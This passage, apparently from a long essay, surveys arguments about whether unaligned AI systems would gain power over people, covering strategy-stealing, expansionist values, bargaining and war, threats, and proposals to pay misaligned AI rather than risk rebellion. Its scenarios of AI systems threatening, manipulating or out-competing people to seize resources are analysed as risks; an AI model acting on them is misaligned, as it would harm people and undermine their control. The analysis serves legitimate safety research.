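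This is a strong objection to counting, but we have a simpler reason to expect some agents to avoid being switched off. An agent that wants to build monuments can't build any while it is off or in Dreamland. That reason depends on what the agent wants and on whether anything else it cares about outweighs the monuments, so we can't use it to predict what most agents would do.

Thorstad also questions whether swapping an agent's rewards around shows what it could easily have wanted. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Listing more crimes increases the number of possible preferences that favour crime, but doesn't make a decent person more likely to commit one. Similarly, he thinks an AI that has learned from human writing is unlikely to end up with random values. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find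 a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

A chatbot's answer to a question like this is weak evidence about how it would act over a long task. In Shen and colleagues' bank task, for example, a team of AI agents proposed a much less ethical plan than a single agent running on the same model. Proposing such a plan is still far from seeking power over humanity, so the result doesn't establish the claim that Thorstad disputes.

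In the maze, too, an option could be useful to the AI even if the AI didn't take it. The AI had a lot of POWER when it was within reach of the corridor's mouth, because it could still decide whether to trap the human. Standing in the mouth would have restricted the AI's movements as well as the human's. Harris reports that in this case, averaged over the goals the AI might have had, it did better by keeping its own options than by restricting the human's.

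## Whether equal capability preserves each side's share

The AI in Harris's grid experiments had a built-in advantage over the human. If both sides had equally good AI, each could presumably do whatever the other did to gain influence, and each might keep its starting share.

Mathematicians use a similar argument, called strategy-stealing, to prove that the second player in games such as noughts and crosses can't have a guaranteed way to win. If one existed, the first player could put her first mark anywhere and then follow the same method, because an extra mark never hurts. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible.

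### Taylor's symmetry proof

Jessica Taylor proves a related result for many players in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. Each player chooses an action, and the game divides one prize among them. The division can also depend on a fact nobody knows yet. The game is symmetric, meaning that if two players swap actions, they also swap shares.

Taylor proves that a group making up at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than 1, can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the prize, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. To do this, the group needs to know how the other players will choose, including the odds they use if they choose at random.

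Suppose 75 of 100 players work together against the other 25. The 75 split into three teams of 25, and each team chooses its actions in the same way as the rivals. All four teams are now the same size and behave alike, so by symmetry each expects a quarter of the prize, and the three cooperating teams together expect three quarters.

A minority has no such guarantee. In one of Taylor's examples, every player picks a number and those who pick the most popular one split the prize. Suppose 51 of 100 players secretly agree on a random number from 1 to 1,000. If the other 49 all pick the same number, they have one chance in 1,000 of matching it and can expect less than 0.05 per cent of the prize.

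A majority can also get less than its proportional share if it can't be divided evenly into groups that each match its rival. Suppose five players each pick red or blue, and those who pick the less popular colour split the prize. Two of them form a team and always pick one of each. If the other three all pick blue, the team's red player takes everything. If they pick two blues and a red, the two red players get half each. So the three players, who are 60 per cent of the players, never get more than half the prize, because two of them can match the rival team but the third adds nothing. Taylor's theorem guarantees them exactly this half, and one of her readers pointed out that games like this rule out a better guarantee.

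Taylor also discusses how hard it would be to copy a rival outside a game. Small groups can probably spy on large ones more easily than the reverse. A deeper problem is that the best way to gain resources depends on where you are and what you have. If your rival owns a port and you own a mine, you gain nothing by buying the same ships. You would need to copy how the rival turns its circumstances into a plan, and Taylor doesn't think it is obvious how to infer that from its behaviour.

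Copying can at least protect a share when people don't know which resources will matter. In *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*, Taylor imagines that the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years, and that each solar panel absorbs only one colour. Suppose 60 of 100 panels absorb green and the rest absorb blue. Someone with ten panels can match this mix by having six green and four blue, and will then produce 10 per cent of the energy whichever colour the sun turns. If she instead had ten green panels and no one else changed theirs, she would produce about 16 per cent of the energy under a green sun and none under a blue one. Taylor thinks the same approach could work for disagreements about how much the distant future matters.

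### Christiano's assumption

Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applies Taylor's argument to the long-run future. He imagines that AI systems with their own goals hold 1 per cent of the world's resources and people hold the other 99 per cent. People could form 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI systems. If each group gained influence as effectively as the AI systems do, all 100 parties would expect equal influence, and people would expect to keep 99 per cent of the total.

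Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence. The influence has to be flexible because people don't yet know what they want in the long run. Hubinger hoped that a neutral optimiser would make such copying possible. But the assumption depends on everything that affects a group's success, including its weaknesses and scruples, so it can fail even if everyone has the same perfectly neutral optimiser.

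Some strategies look easy to copy. If an AI finds a good way to make money, an AI working for people can use the same method and pay the money into a different bank account. Other strategies work only for a majority. For example, people can favour partners who share their values, but a rival with unusual values who does the same will have far fewer partners to choose from.

Taylor's proof also assumes a prize of fixed size. Christiano thinks the long-run future roughly fits this assumption, because most of what anyone can eventually achieve depends on distant stars. People's decisions might bring space settlement forward by decades, but that hardly matters when the stars last for billions of years. He thinks that, apart from affecting the risk of extinction, people mainly affect how much weight different values get.

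Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true, but is close enough that researchers can start from it and then study how it might fail. It also gives them an easier target, because they would only have to build AI that lets people compete on equal terms, rather than AI that outperforms every rival. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed that people with 99 per cent of resources would probably keep them if they had solved alignment and weren't fighting each other, but he wasn't sure how they would reach that position. In the scenarios that worry him most, people deploy AI without solving alignment, and he expects the unaligned systems to end up with most of the resources.

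### When tools serve only some goals

Christiano lists eleven ways his assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may learn to build very capable AI without learning how to give it the goals they want. If every capable AI wanted to make paperclips, building one would be an excellent plan for someone who also wanted paperclips and a terrible one for everyone else.

Institutions could have a similar bias. If large organisations work best when they pursue easily measured targets, those targets will have an advantage over other values. Christiano thinks this is a real problem but a smaller one, because most organisations are still weak compared with the people in them. A company with 10,000 employees might be much smarter than any one person, but it uses most of its influence to provide people with wages and dividends.

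Agents with simple goals may also find it easier to work together. Several AI systems could write down a compromise between their goals and pursue it together. People who haven't decided what they want can't do this as easily, and would have to agree on how to govern anything they produced together. Christiano credits Dai with this objection, but doesn't expect it to be a big problem. People could divide the proceeds fairly, or hold a lottery for control and bargain beforehand about what the winner may do. The damage depends on how much the AI systems gain from cooperating. If cooperation made them twice as effective as each human group, their share would rise from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent.

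Christiano thinks the most obvious way copying has failed historically is that each generation hands the world to a new one with different values. A sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the future could do little to make people carry them out today. Christiano isn't very worried about this, partly because he sympathises with future generations and partly because he thinks machines may make most decisions within 60 years, which would make the handover optional. He is more concerned about unfamiliar changes, such as genetic engineering that alters what people want. He also mentions that many civilisations like ours might exist in simulations, which could make the best strategies very strange, but he sees no particular reason people couldn't copy them.

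### People as a weak point

An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release a plague or wreck the ecosystems that people depend on. People couldn't make the same threat in return, but they could threaten the power stations and factories that the AI needs, so it isn't certain which side would be more vulnerable.

An AI that serves people has a particular reason to keep them alive, because it may need them to work out what they want. Christiano suggests that, in an emergency, it could put some people into cold storage and revive them later, which would remove some of the rival's advantage. Most people would hate this, and he doesn't expect it to be necessary.

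Protecting people from manipulation may be harder than protecting them from physical attack. If an AI's goal is "whatever Paul wants", a rival can persuade Paul to want something else without having to attack the AI or kill him. Paul could avoid this by talking to others only under strict controls, but many people who would agree to live somewhere safe would refuse to be cut off from everyone they know.

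Some values may also be easier to spread than others. Christiano imagines that a simple ideology such as "maximize the complexity of the universe" might win more converts than a subtle one, so its supporters could use persuasion in a way that others couldn't copy. He thinks this matters more than people's physical fragility because it could happen before anyone builds very powerful AI. Hackenburg and colleagues showed how persuasive AI can be, but they didn't test whether simple values are easier to spread than complex ones.

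### Threats and recklessness

Suppose 99 per cent of agents want one kind of future and 1 per cent want another. The minority might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything. The majority can't make the same threat because it has much more to lose. Christiano is unsure how serious this problem is, but he can imagine it being a big deal.

Recklessness can help an agent even if it never makes a threat. Suppose a cautious group and a reckless group are racing to build a powerful technology. The cautious group values winning at 3, losing to the other group at 2 and a disaster at 0. The reckless group values winning at 3 and everything else at 0. A group that rushes has a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If neither rushes, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning.

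The cautious group moves first and can rush, wait or concede. If it waits, the reckless group will rush, because a 60 per cent chance of winning is worth 1.8 to it and a 50 per cent chance only 1.5. Waiting is therefore worth 1.2 to the cautious group, while rushing is worth 1.8 and conceding 2, so it concedes. Both groups have the same technology and options, and no disaster happens, but the reckless group wins because it doesn't mind the risk.

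A disaster leaves both sides with nothing, so the race isn't constant-sum and Taylor's theorem doesn't apply. Christiano doesn't think recklessness is a major problem, because causing extinction deliberately seems much easier than causing it by accident. Dai replied that some people might try to cause extinction, for instance to end suffering. Christiano agreed that anyone who wanted a barren universe would have an advantage.

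### Spending on the present

People also want things other than long-run influence. If AI systems own 1 per cent of resources and invest everything, while people own 99 per cent and invest a tenth of it, the two sides invest 1 unit and 9.9 units. The AI systems end up with about 9 per cent of the total. They would match people's share only if people invested about 1 per cent of what they had.

Christiano answers by counting only the resources that people devote to the long term. The AI systems then start with 9 per cent instead of 1 per cent, but both sides can use the same strategies from then on. He considers this a one-time advantage and suggests that the majority could reverse some of it by taxing savers.

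Dai found this answer "too glib" because people might, after thinking more carefully, wish they had cared much more about the long-term future. In that case, even a one-time loss could waste much of what the universe has to offer. Christiano said he was also worried that people would fail to understand the long term, and in particular that they might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

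Scruples are harder to treat as spending, because a rival willing to gain resources by cheating or violence can grow faster than people who refuse to, and its advantage may be ongoing. Christiano accepts that strong scruples probably make the assumption fail unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous.

### Dai's objections

Dai and Christiano spend much of the rest of their exchange on how an obedient AI could compete with an ambitious one. Christiano wants AI to follow its users' short-term preferences, such as their wish to stay in control, instead of pursuing a long-term goal of its own. Dai thinks this would make the AI less competitive, because a rival may have a subtle plan that will pay off in 50 years, and people can't tell their AI to copy a plan they don't understand.

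Christiano replied that the AI doesn't need to observe the rival's plan, because it can use the same methods the rival used to find it and look for resources that would be useful for many long-term goals. By "short-term preferences" he means something closer to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", interpreted as the user would after careful thought, than to an instruction to start a car company. If the user expects other agents' resources to be more useful, the AI should recognize that the user would want it to gather the same kind.

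Dai answered with an example from chess. Someone playing against a superhuman computer may know that it is gaining better positions, but not which move to make in response. They could let their own computer play to win, but then it would make every decision. Christiano didn't have time to continue the discussion. His earlier reply shows that an AI can look for good strategies without copying anyone, but Dai is right that people would still have to trust it with plans they couldn't follow, and whether they can do so safely is again a question about alignment.

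In another of Dai's examples, an AI gains resources by running vast numbers of computations that suffer. People could copy this strategy to keep their share of influence, but only by creating the kind of harm they wanted to prevent. Dai added that a rival might choose such a method because others wouldn't copy it, though Christiano wasn't sure this was possible.

Christiano points out that a large coalition doesn't have to rely on copying, because "a majority can simply stop a minority from doing something bad". This answers several of the objections if the majority notices in time and can agree on what to do. It works less well against a minority that can credibly threaten to destroy everything, or one that the majority doesn't recognise as dangerous until it has grown.

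### Values that favour expansion

In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether good values would lose to others even if people knew how to make AI pursue their values. He distinguishes this from ordinary arms races, in which both sides would prefer fewer weapons and could benefit from an agreement. An agreement is much harder if one side likes what the race produces.

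Carlsmith's extreme example is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Such an agent would be willing to burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, whereas a paperclip maximiser would rather not, because it wants the resources to make paperclips.

A simple model shows why a rival might not want to copy it. Two sides each own 50 units of resources and compete for a new galaxy worth 100 units. Each side burns some of its resources to launch ships, and its share of the galaxy equals its share of the total resources burned.

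| What the two sides do | First side ends with | Second side ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Agree to burn almost nothing | Almost 100 | Almost 100 |
| Each burns the amount that leaves it with most | 75 | 75 |
| First side burns the amount that leaves it with most, second burns everything | 59 | 71 |
| Both burn everything | 50 | 50 |

In the second row, each side keeps its half but ends up with 25 units less than it could have had, a loss that an agreement would prevent. In the third row, the second side cares only about expanding, so it burns everything it has. The first side's best response is to burn about 21 units, which wins it 29 per cent of the new galaxy. It could keep half of what remains by burning everything too, but would then have only 50 units instead of 59. Both sides can use the expansionist strategy, but the side that wants the resources for something else gives up more by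 doing so.

The model's assumption that burning more energy always wins more territory may be false. A ship travelling at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light needs about 3.5 times as much kinetic energy as one travelling at 99 per cent, but arrives only 0.9 per cent sooner. Over a million light years, that is still a lead of about 9,000 years, which could matter if the first to arrive can keep everyone else out. A rival could also spend the extra energy on sending more ships. But if defence in space is much easier than attack, an expansionist agent could claim empty galaxies quickly without being able to take those that others have already settled. One critic of Carlsmith's argument guesses there is an 80 per cent chance that defence is much easier.

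Carlsmith also discusses more ordinary handicaps. An agent that refuses to lie may lose to one that is willing to, and an agent that stops to ask whether its plans cause suffering may lose to one that never considers it. Agents that don't care whether their successors share their values can also skip checking for this, so they may be able to copy themselves more freely.

In the discussion after the talk, Carlsmith admitted that choosing locust-like values as the rival was a little unfair. It would be surprising if good values could match every possible value system, but the few that beat them may never exist in the world. A company might have little reason to build an AI that destroys resources for no further purpose. Milder versions seem more likely, such as an AI that learned to value growth because growth helped it succeed in training.

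He proposes preventing such agents from arising or from growing too powerful. He finds such control frightening, partly because of the risk of tyranny that worried Hanson and partly because it might stop people from discovering better ways to live, but he still thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of it. He is less sure that a world of unrestrained competition would be worthless, since its inhabitants would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and might therefore be conscious, though they could then also suffer.

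### How small differences in growth add up

A much smaller preference for expansion than Carlsmith's example could have large effects over time. Suppose a minority starts with 1 per cent of all wealth and reinvests its whole return of 5 per cent a year. The majority earns the same return but spends a fifth of it, so its wealth grows by 4 per cent a year. After t years, the minority's share is

1.05^t / (1.05^t + 99 × 1.04^t).

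After 100 years, the minority has only about 2.6 per cent. It reaches 10 per cent after about 250 years and half after about 480. After 1,000 years, it has more than 99 per cent.

Christiano's savings example has a milder result because the difference occurs only once. If people set aside a tenth of their resources once and those resources then grow as fast as the AI's, the AI stays at 9 per cent. If people keep spending a larger share of their income than the AI does, the AI's advantage keeps growing.

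### What could break the trend

Two groups can't grow at different rates forever in a finite world. A civilisation that used all the sunlight reaching Earth and then increased its energy use by 4 per cent a year would need the Sun's entire output after about 550 years. Better technology might keep wealth growing after that, but probably not at the same rate for long.

If all growth stopped after 300 years, the minority would have about 15 per cent and could gain no more by investing. Its share would have changed, but it would not have control. This assumes that people can defend what they own. Once there is nothing left to claim, an agent can grow only at someone else's expense.

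The majority could also act sooner. An annual tax of about 0.95 per cent on the minority's wealth would cut its growth from 5 to 4 per cent and keep its share at 1 per cent. The tax would be easiest to impose early, when the minority is small, but people might see little reason for it while the minority's share is rising by a fraction of a percentage point each decade. The tax would also have to apply everywhere, since a minority that had moved to another star might pay nothing. Preventing the minority from leaving would require the kind of control that worries Carlsmith.

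Another possible answer is for the majority to delay its spending. If it reinvested its whole return for 1,000 years, it would keep its 99 per cent and have about 14,000 times as much wealth as if it had spent a fifth of the return each year. It could then use this wealth as it chose. But people who are hungry or ill now can't wait 1,000 years, and their descendants may not want to spend the money on what their ancestors intended.

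But they may not have to give up much if their present needs are satiable. Suppose the majority's spending stays at its original first-year level. It becomes a smaller and smaller part of the majority's income, so the majority's growth rate soon approaches 5 per cent. The minority's share then rises from 1 per cent to about 1.25 per cent and stays there. The minority takes over in the original example because the majority's spending grows with its wealth.

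A fixed budget doesn't help if the minority grows faster for some other reason. Suppose the minority earns 6 per cent because it ignores safety, while the majority earns 5 per cent. Even if the majority spends nothing, it will fall behind almost as quickly as before. To keep its share, the majority would have to ignore safety too or stop the minority from doing so.

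## When capable agents bargain and when they fight

Stopping a rival by force takes a lot of resources, so both sides may prefer a deal. Agents with satiable goals can easily make one, but when two sects with linear goals divide 100 units of land, each can gain only what the other loses. That result assumes there is only one kind of resource and that the sects can do nothing except divide it.

### How linear agents can gain together

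Suppose the two sects settle space instead, and each owns 50 nearby star systems and 50 distant ones. The first sect wants its monuments close to home, so it values a nearby system at 2 and a distant one at 1. The second values every system at 1. If the first sect swaps its 50 distant systems for 40 nearby ones, the value of its holdings rises from 150 to 180, and the second ends up with 110 systems instead of 100. Both sects' values are still linear, but they differ on how much a nearby system is worth relative to a distant one.

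Differences in skill can also make trade worthwhile. If one sect is relatively better at quarrying stone and the other at carrying it, each can specialise. Disagreement can lead both sides to expect a gain from a bet. Suppose the first sect thinks a new engine has a 70 per cent chance of working and the second thinks 40 per cent. If they bet 10 units on it at even odds, the first expects to gain 4 units and the second 2, although one of them will lose 10.

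Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, find gains from betting less convincing than gains from different tastes, because beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong. They count a trade as an improvement only if some shared set of beliefs could make it attractive to everyone. The swap of star systems passes this test, but the bet fails it because no single probability gives both sects an expected gain.

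Linear agents can pool resources for things they both need. If both sects want the result of a physics experiment that uses 10 units of resources, they save 5 units each by running it once, jointly. The same goes for defence against anything that threatens them both, such as hostile aliens.

Their values may also overlap. Suppose ten agents have one unit of resources each. An agent that spends its unit on its own monument gains 1, while a unit spent on parks gives all ten agents 0.5 each. Acting alone, each agent builds a monument and ends up with 1, but if they all agree to build parks, each ends up with 5. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives an example in which switching from goods that only one person values to goods that everyone values raises each person's utility from 1 to 1,000.

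Finally, one object might serve two goals, like a monument that honours both sects' gods. This is probably rare for agents that want as much as possible of something specific. A shared monument will usually need more stone than either sect's ideal design, and if it needs more than twice as much, the sects would do better to build separately.

Some of these gains may disappear once technology is mature. Agents with superintelligent advisers may rarely disagree about the odds, which would leave them little to bet on. Comparative advantage may also fade if everyone uses the same best methods, though it could matter a lot before then. Much of the research worth sharing would presumably be finished. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) expect other reasons for trade to survive. Groups could still value different places and natural resources, and some could be more patient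 than others. They could also differ in their willingness to take risks that no technology can remove, such as finding that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy.

But Moorhouse and MacAskill think large gains are especially unlikely between agents that are linear and care about the far future as much as the present. If each agent's best use of resources is very specific, a compromise may achieve little more than letting each use its own share separately. So linear agents' interests aren't necessarily zero-sum, but the gains from trade could still be small compared with what each agent could win or lose in dividing the resources.

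### Moral trade

The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "moral trade" for exchanges between people with different moral views, after which each thinks the world is better or their obligations are better met. In *Moral Trade*, he contrasts this with ordinary trade, where each party feels better off. In an example from Effective Altruism Concepts' *Moral trade*, Paul becomes a vegetarian in return for Greg giving 1 per cent of his income to charities that fight poverty. Each already thought both changes would be good, but cared more about the one the other could make.

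Moorhouse and MacAskill think gains of this kind could be enormous. Suppose most people would be content with a pleasant, recognisable utopia, while a minority wants to create as much well-being as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach. Both would get nearly everything they wanted, because the majority's goal is satiable.

Similar values can make a deal harder. In another of their examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but believe in different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie probably has more to gain from trading with Claudia than with Bob, because no single act of worship can satisfy both Annie and Bob. Hedonists and people who prize wisdom might reach a deal more easily, since they could create a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

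Moorhouse and MacAskill also give a reason to doubt that abundance will make people easier to satisfy. A person usually has some desires she can satisfy quickly, such as those for food and comfort, and others she can hardly ever satisfy fully. As she gets richer, she satisfies the first kind and spends a growing share of her wealth on the second. These could be altruistic, but she might also want more galaxies than her rival, or ever more shrines to herself. Her behaviour therefore becomes more linear even though her values haven't changed.

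They find little sign that wealth makes people more altruistic. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that return. This is weak evidence about people millions of times richer, but it suggests that the timing of a deal matters. Someone who would happily give up her claim to distant galaxies today in exchange for a comfortable life might demand much more once she has one.

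### Why there is usually a deal better than war

Even if two linear agents have nothing to trade, they can both gain by not destroying things. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist explanations for war* that, under very broad conditions, there are settlements that rational states would all prefer to a risky and costly fight.

Suppose two countries, North and South, both claim a territory worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would do 0.1 worth of damage to each. War is then worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each. Any peaceful split that gives North between 0.4 and 0.6 also leaves South with between 0.4 and 0.6, so both prefer it to war. If North had an 80 per cent chance of winning, its range would move to between 0.7 and 0.9 but stay just as wide.

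The width of the range equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting. If AI reduced each side's losses to 0.01, the countries would have to agree on a split between 0.49 and 0.51 to avoid war. Some peaceful split would still be better for both than war, but they would have much less room for error.

Whether agents bargain or fight also depends on their attitudes to risk. An agent whose utility is linear in its share of a territory values an even chance of winning all of it the same as a guaranteed half. If an agent's utility is the square root of its share, the gamble is worth only a guaranteed 0.25, so two such agents would accept any split that gives each between 0.25 and 0.75, even if war itself did no damage. If an agent's utility is the square of its share, the gamble is worth about 0.71. Two such agents can't both get 0.71 of the territory, so they would rather fight unless war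 would do enough damage to deter them.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* applies this to a scenario in which the United States and China each expect a 50 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage from AI. If both are risk-averse, they should prefer an agreement to share resources over a race for everything. They would have to make the agreement before they knew who was ahead, because after that the likely winner would have less reason to sign.

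Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to be cautious about resources in this way, so that they would choose $40 for certain over a 50 per cent chance of $100. A misaligned system might then accept a modest payment instead of attempting a rebellion that would probably fail. A system with square-root utility would value a 10 per cent chance of controlling everything the same as receiving 1 per cent of it for certain, while one with linear utility would need 10 per cent.

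Some AI systems might want even less. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers should consider giving AI systems what they want when doing so is safe and takes few resources, because refusing "needlessly turns a cooperative situation into an adversarial one". The leading candidate for this approach is a system that wants high reward but doesn't much care about influencing the world. For either proposal to work, the AI would have to believe that people will give it what they promised.

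### Why rational agents still fight

Fearon argues that war is puzzling because both sides could have had the same result on average without the destruction. He concludes that war between rational states has essentially two possible explanations. States have reason to hide or exaggerate what they know about their own strength and resolve, and they can't always commit to keeping a bargain.

Suppose North knows that war would cost South either 0.1 or 0.4, and thinks the two are equally likely. A tough South, with the lower cost, will reject anything below 0.4, while a weak South will accept 0.1. If North offers 0.4, it avoids war and keeps 0.6. If it offers 0.1, it keeps 0.9 when South is weak and fights a war worth 0.4 to North when South is tough, for an average of 0.65. North therefore makes the low offer, and the countries go to war whenever South is tough. South can't prevent this just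 by saying it is tough, because a weak South would say the same.

The second problem can cause war even when neither country has secrets. Suppose the countries are equally strong today, but South will soon be strong enough to win 80 per cent of the time. North can expect 0.4 if it fights now, but only 0.1 if it fights later, so South will then need to offer it only slightly more than 0.1 to keep the peace. South would promise North 0.45 forever to avoid a war today, but nothing will make it keep that promise once it is stronger.

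Some stakes, such as a holy site, also seem impossible to share. The countries could toss a coin for it, which would give each the same chance of winning as an evenly matched war, without the death and destruction. But the loser could still start a war. Powell (2006) therefore argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem, because the countries wouldn't need to divide the site if both could bind themselves to accept the result of the toss.

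### Which causes of war intelligence removes

Intelligence alone doesn't make an agent's promises believable or its secrets visible. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) think advanced AI systems may still be much better than people at making believable promises and revealing private information. An AI could let a rival inspect a copy of it, which might reveal what it would accept and which promises it would keep. Two AI systems could also jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

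If a tough South could prove its toughness, North would offer 0.4 to a South with proof. North would infer that a South without proof was weak and offer it 0.1. Neither offer would lead to war. But the proof might also expose a secret weapon or a weakness. To avoid this, Clifton and colleagues suggest that each side could send a copy of itself to inspect the other's copy and report back only what the two sides need to bargain.

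In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton study agents that can make disclosure depend on a commitment by the other side. For example, South might reveal its weapon only if North has bound itself not to exploit the information. DiGiovanni and Clifton report that such agents always have an efficient equilibrium available, meaning a stable set of strategies with no wasteful conflict. The agents would still need to check that the copies they inspected were genuine, and a superintelligence might be good at making fakes.

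Clifton and colleagues give three reasons why AI systems might fail to reach this point. Systems might learn to start wars before they learn to make themselves transparent. Redesigning themselves could also take so long that a rival would overtake them. Even very advanced civilisations might be too complicated to check, if the only way to find out how willing they are to fight is to run simulations of them that take a lot of computation.

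An AI could also change its own goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an AI might do this to become better at cooperating, promising, threatening and resisting blackmail. For example, an AI that made itself value honesty for its own sake would have a reason to keep its word even when lying would benefit it. Miller and colleagues see a conflict with the orthogonality thesis, because an agent's intelligence would influence which goals it ended up with. But the thesis covers only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it could hold even if most of the possible agents would choose to change their goals.

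### Incompatible demands

Better commitments can also lead to fights. Suppose two AI systems must each commit to a minimum share of a resource without knowing what the other has committed to. Each thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the other will settle for 30 per cent and a 25 per cent chance that it will insist on at least half. If their demands total more than 100 per cent, they fight, and each ends up with 10 per cent. Demanding 70 per cent brings an average of 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 10 = 55 per cent, while demanding half can't bring more than half, so both demand 70 per cent and end up fighting.

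Neither system has lied or broken a promise. Clifton and colleagues conclude that more transparency and better commitments can't fully solve this problem, because agents sometimes have to commit while still uncertain about each other's commitments. Of the causes of war they consider, this one seems most likely to persist among very intelligent agents.

Smarter agents could make more flexible commitments. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes agents that choose programs to bargain for them. A program might demand everything if it can prove that the other program would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. Programs can also include a fallback, so that two AI systems whose first demands clash bargain again under different rules instead of fighting. This helps only if the fallback doesn't lead to more extreme first demands, and the second-round demands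 could also clash.

Agents in DiGiovanni's model can also choose not to learn things. Suppose Alice plans to adopt a fair bargaining program but can't yet prove that she will. Bob might rush to commit to a high demand, hoping she will give in when she hears about it. If Alice cuts off communication until she is ready, Bob gains nothing by rushing. But Bob can do the same, and then neither knows what the other has committed to. Unlike most earlier work on bargaining between programs, the model doesn't assume that the agents reach an equilibrium.

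War may also appeal to an agent that enjoys its opponent's losses. Clifton and colleagues think it unlikely that an agent would be so spiteful that it would lose nothing by going to war, but milder spite would still narrow the range of acceptable deals. They warn that training could produce spite, because a system can succeed by harming others if developers keep whichever AI systems score highest relative to their opponents. The developers would then have trained it towards a positional goal, even if they only wanted it to be good at its job.

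### Threats

In a trade, both sides do at least as well as if they had never met, but a threat can leave its target worse off. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't care about them at all. Alice can threaten to mistreat a large number of animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, Bob would probably prefer that Alice had never existed.

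Moorhouse and MacAskill see a serious risk that threats will prevent trade from leading to a good future. If people with the best values are also the least willing to threaten others, they could lose most of their resources to extortion without anyone carrying out a threat. Threats that are carried out could be even worse. Suppose agents use 1 per cent of all resources to punish each other, and each unit used this way does 100 times as much harm as a unit used well does good. The harm would then slightly outweigh the good done by using the other 99 per cent well.

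Intelligence could help both the agent making a threat and the agent being threatened. A smarter agent may be better at finding what its victim most fears and at proving that it isn't bluffing. Clifton and colleagues point out that more credible commitments could embolden agents to make threats more often. But a potential victim could also commit to never giving in, which would remove the reason to threaten it if the threatener learns of this before making its own commitment.

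One proposed defence against threats is a surrogate goal. Developers would design an AI to respond to a threat of something harmless, such as running simulations of clouds, exactly as it would to a threat against what its users care about. A threatener could then extract just as much by threatening to simulate clouds, and if bargaining failed, carrying out the threat would do no harm. A surrogate goal therefore limits the damage from threats that are carried out, but it doesn't prevent extortion, because the victim still loses resources when it gives in.

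Laws could also forbid threats, but Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that everyone would accept such a system or that it would last. An agent that expects to gain from threats has a reason to refuse. Moorhouse and MacAskill also note that there is very little public writing about threats, partly because learning about them can make people more likely to use them.

### The cost of an armed peace

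Agents that never go to war may still waste a lot of resources preparing for it, because weapons improve their bargaining position. The economist Jack Hirshleifer developed a model of this trade-off. *Economics of Conflict* (Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas, 2007) works through it in detail.

Two sides start with R units of resources each. Each chooses how much to spend on fighting, F, and uses the rest for production. Each unit used for production yields A units of income, and all the income goes into a common pool. The first side's share of the pool is

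p₁ = F₁^m / (F₁^m + F₂^m).

The number m measures how decisive fighting is. If one side spends twice as much on fighting as the other, it gets two thirds of the pool when m is 1 and eight ninths when m is 3. The share can also be read as the chance of winning the whole pool, which makes no difference to agents that value resources linearly.

When the two sides are spending the same amount, one more unit of fighting raises a side's share by m/(4F). The pool is 2A(R − F), so the side gains their product, mA(R − F)/(2F). But that unit would also have produced A units of income, half of which the side would have kept. Neither side wants to change its spending when the gain equals this loss of A/2, which happens when

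F = R × m/(1 + m).

Each side is left with an income of AR/(1 + m). The table shows the results when both start with 100 units.

| Productivity (A) | Decisiveness (m) | Each side spends on fighting | Each side's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 1 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 3 | 75 | 25 |
| 2 | 3 | 75 | 50 |

Doubling productivity doubles both incomes. The pool is now worth more to capture, but the resources used for fighting could also have produced more. These two effects cancel, so neither side fights more than before. Raising m from 1 to 3 halves both incomes, because a small lead in fighting now wins much more of the pool and each side puts more resources into getting one. If AI did both at once, both sides would have the same incomes as before, despite being twice as productive.

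AI might also double the effectiveness of both sides' weapons without changing m. This would leave the shares unchanged, as with the two campaigns competing for a single seat. So in this model, equal improvements in production help both sides, while equal improvements in weapons cancel out. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also discuss a formula that uses the difference between the two sides' weapons instead of the ratio. Under that formula, doubling the effectiveness of both would help the stronger side. They knew of no empirical estimates showing which formula is closer to the truth.

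### When the weaker side gains

Unequal resources lead to what Hirshleifer called the paradox of power. Suppose one side has 120 units and the other 80, with A and m both equal to 1. Each still spends 50 on fighting, so they split the pool of 100 equally. The poorer side spends a larger fraction of its resources on fighting because it has less to lose from giving up production.

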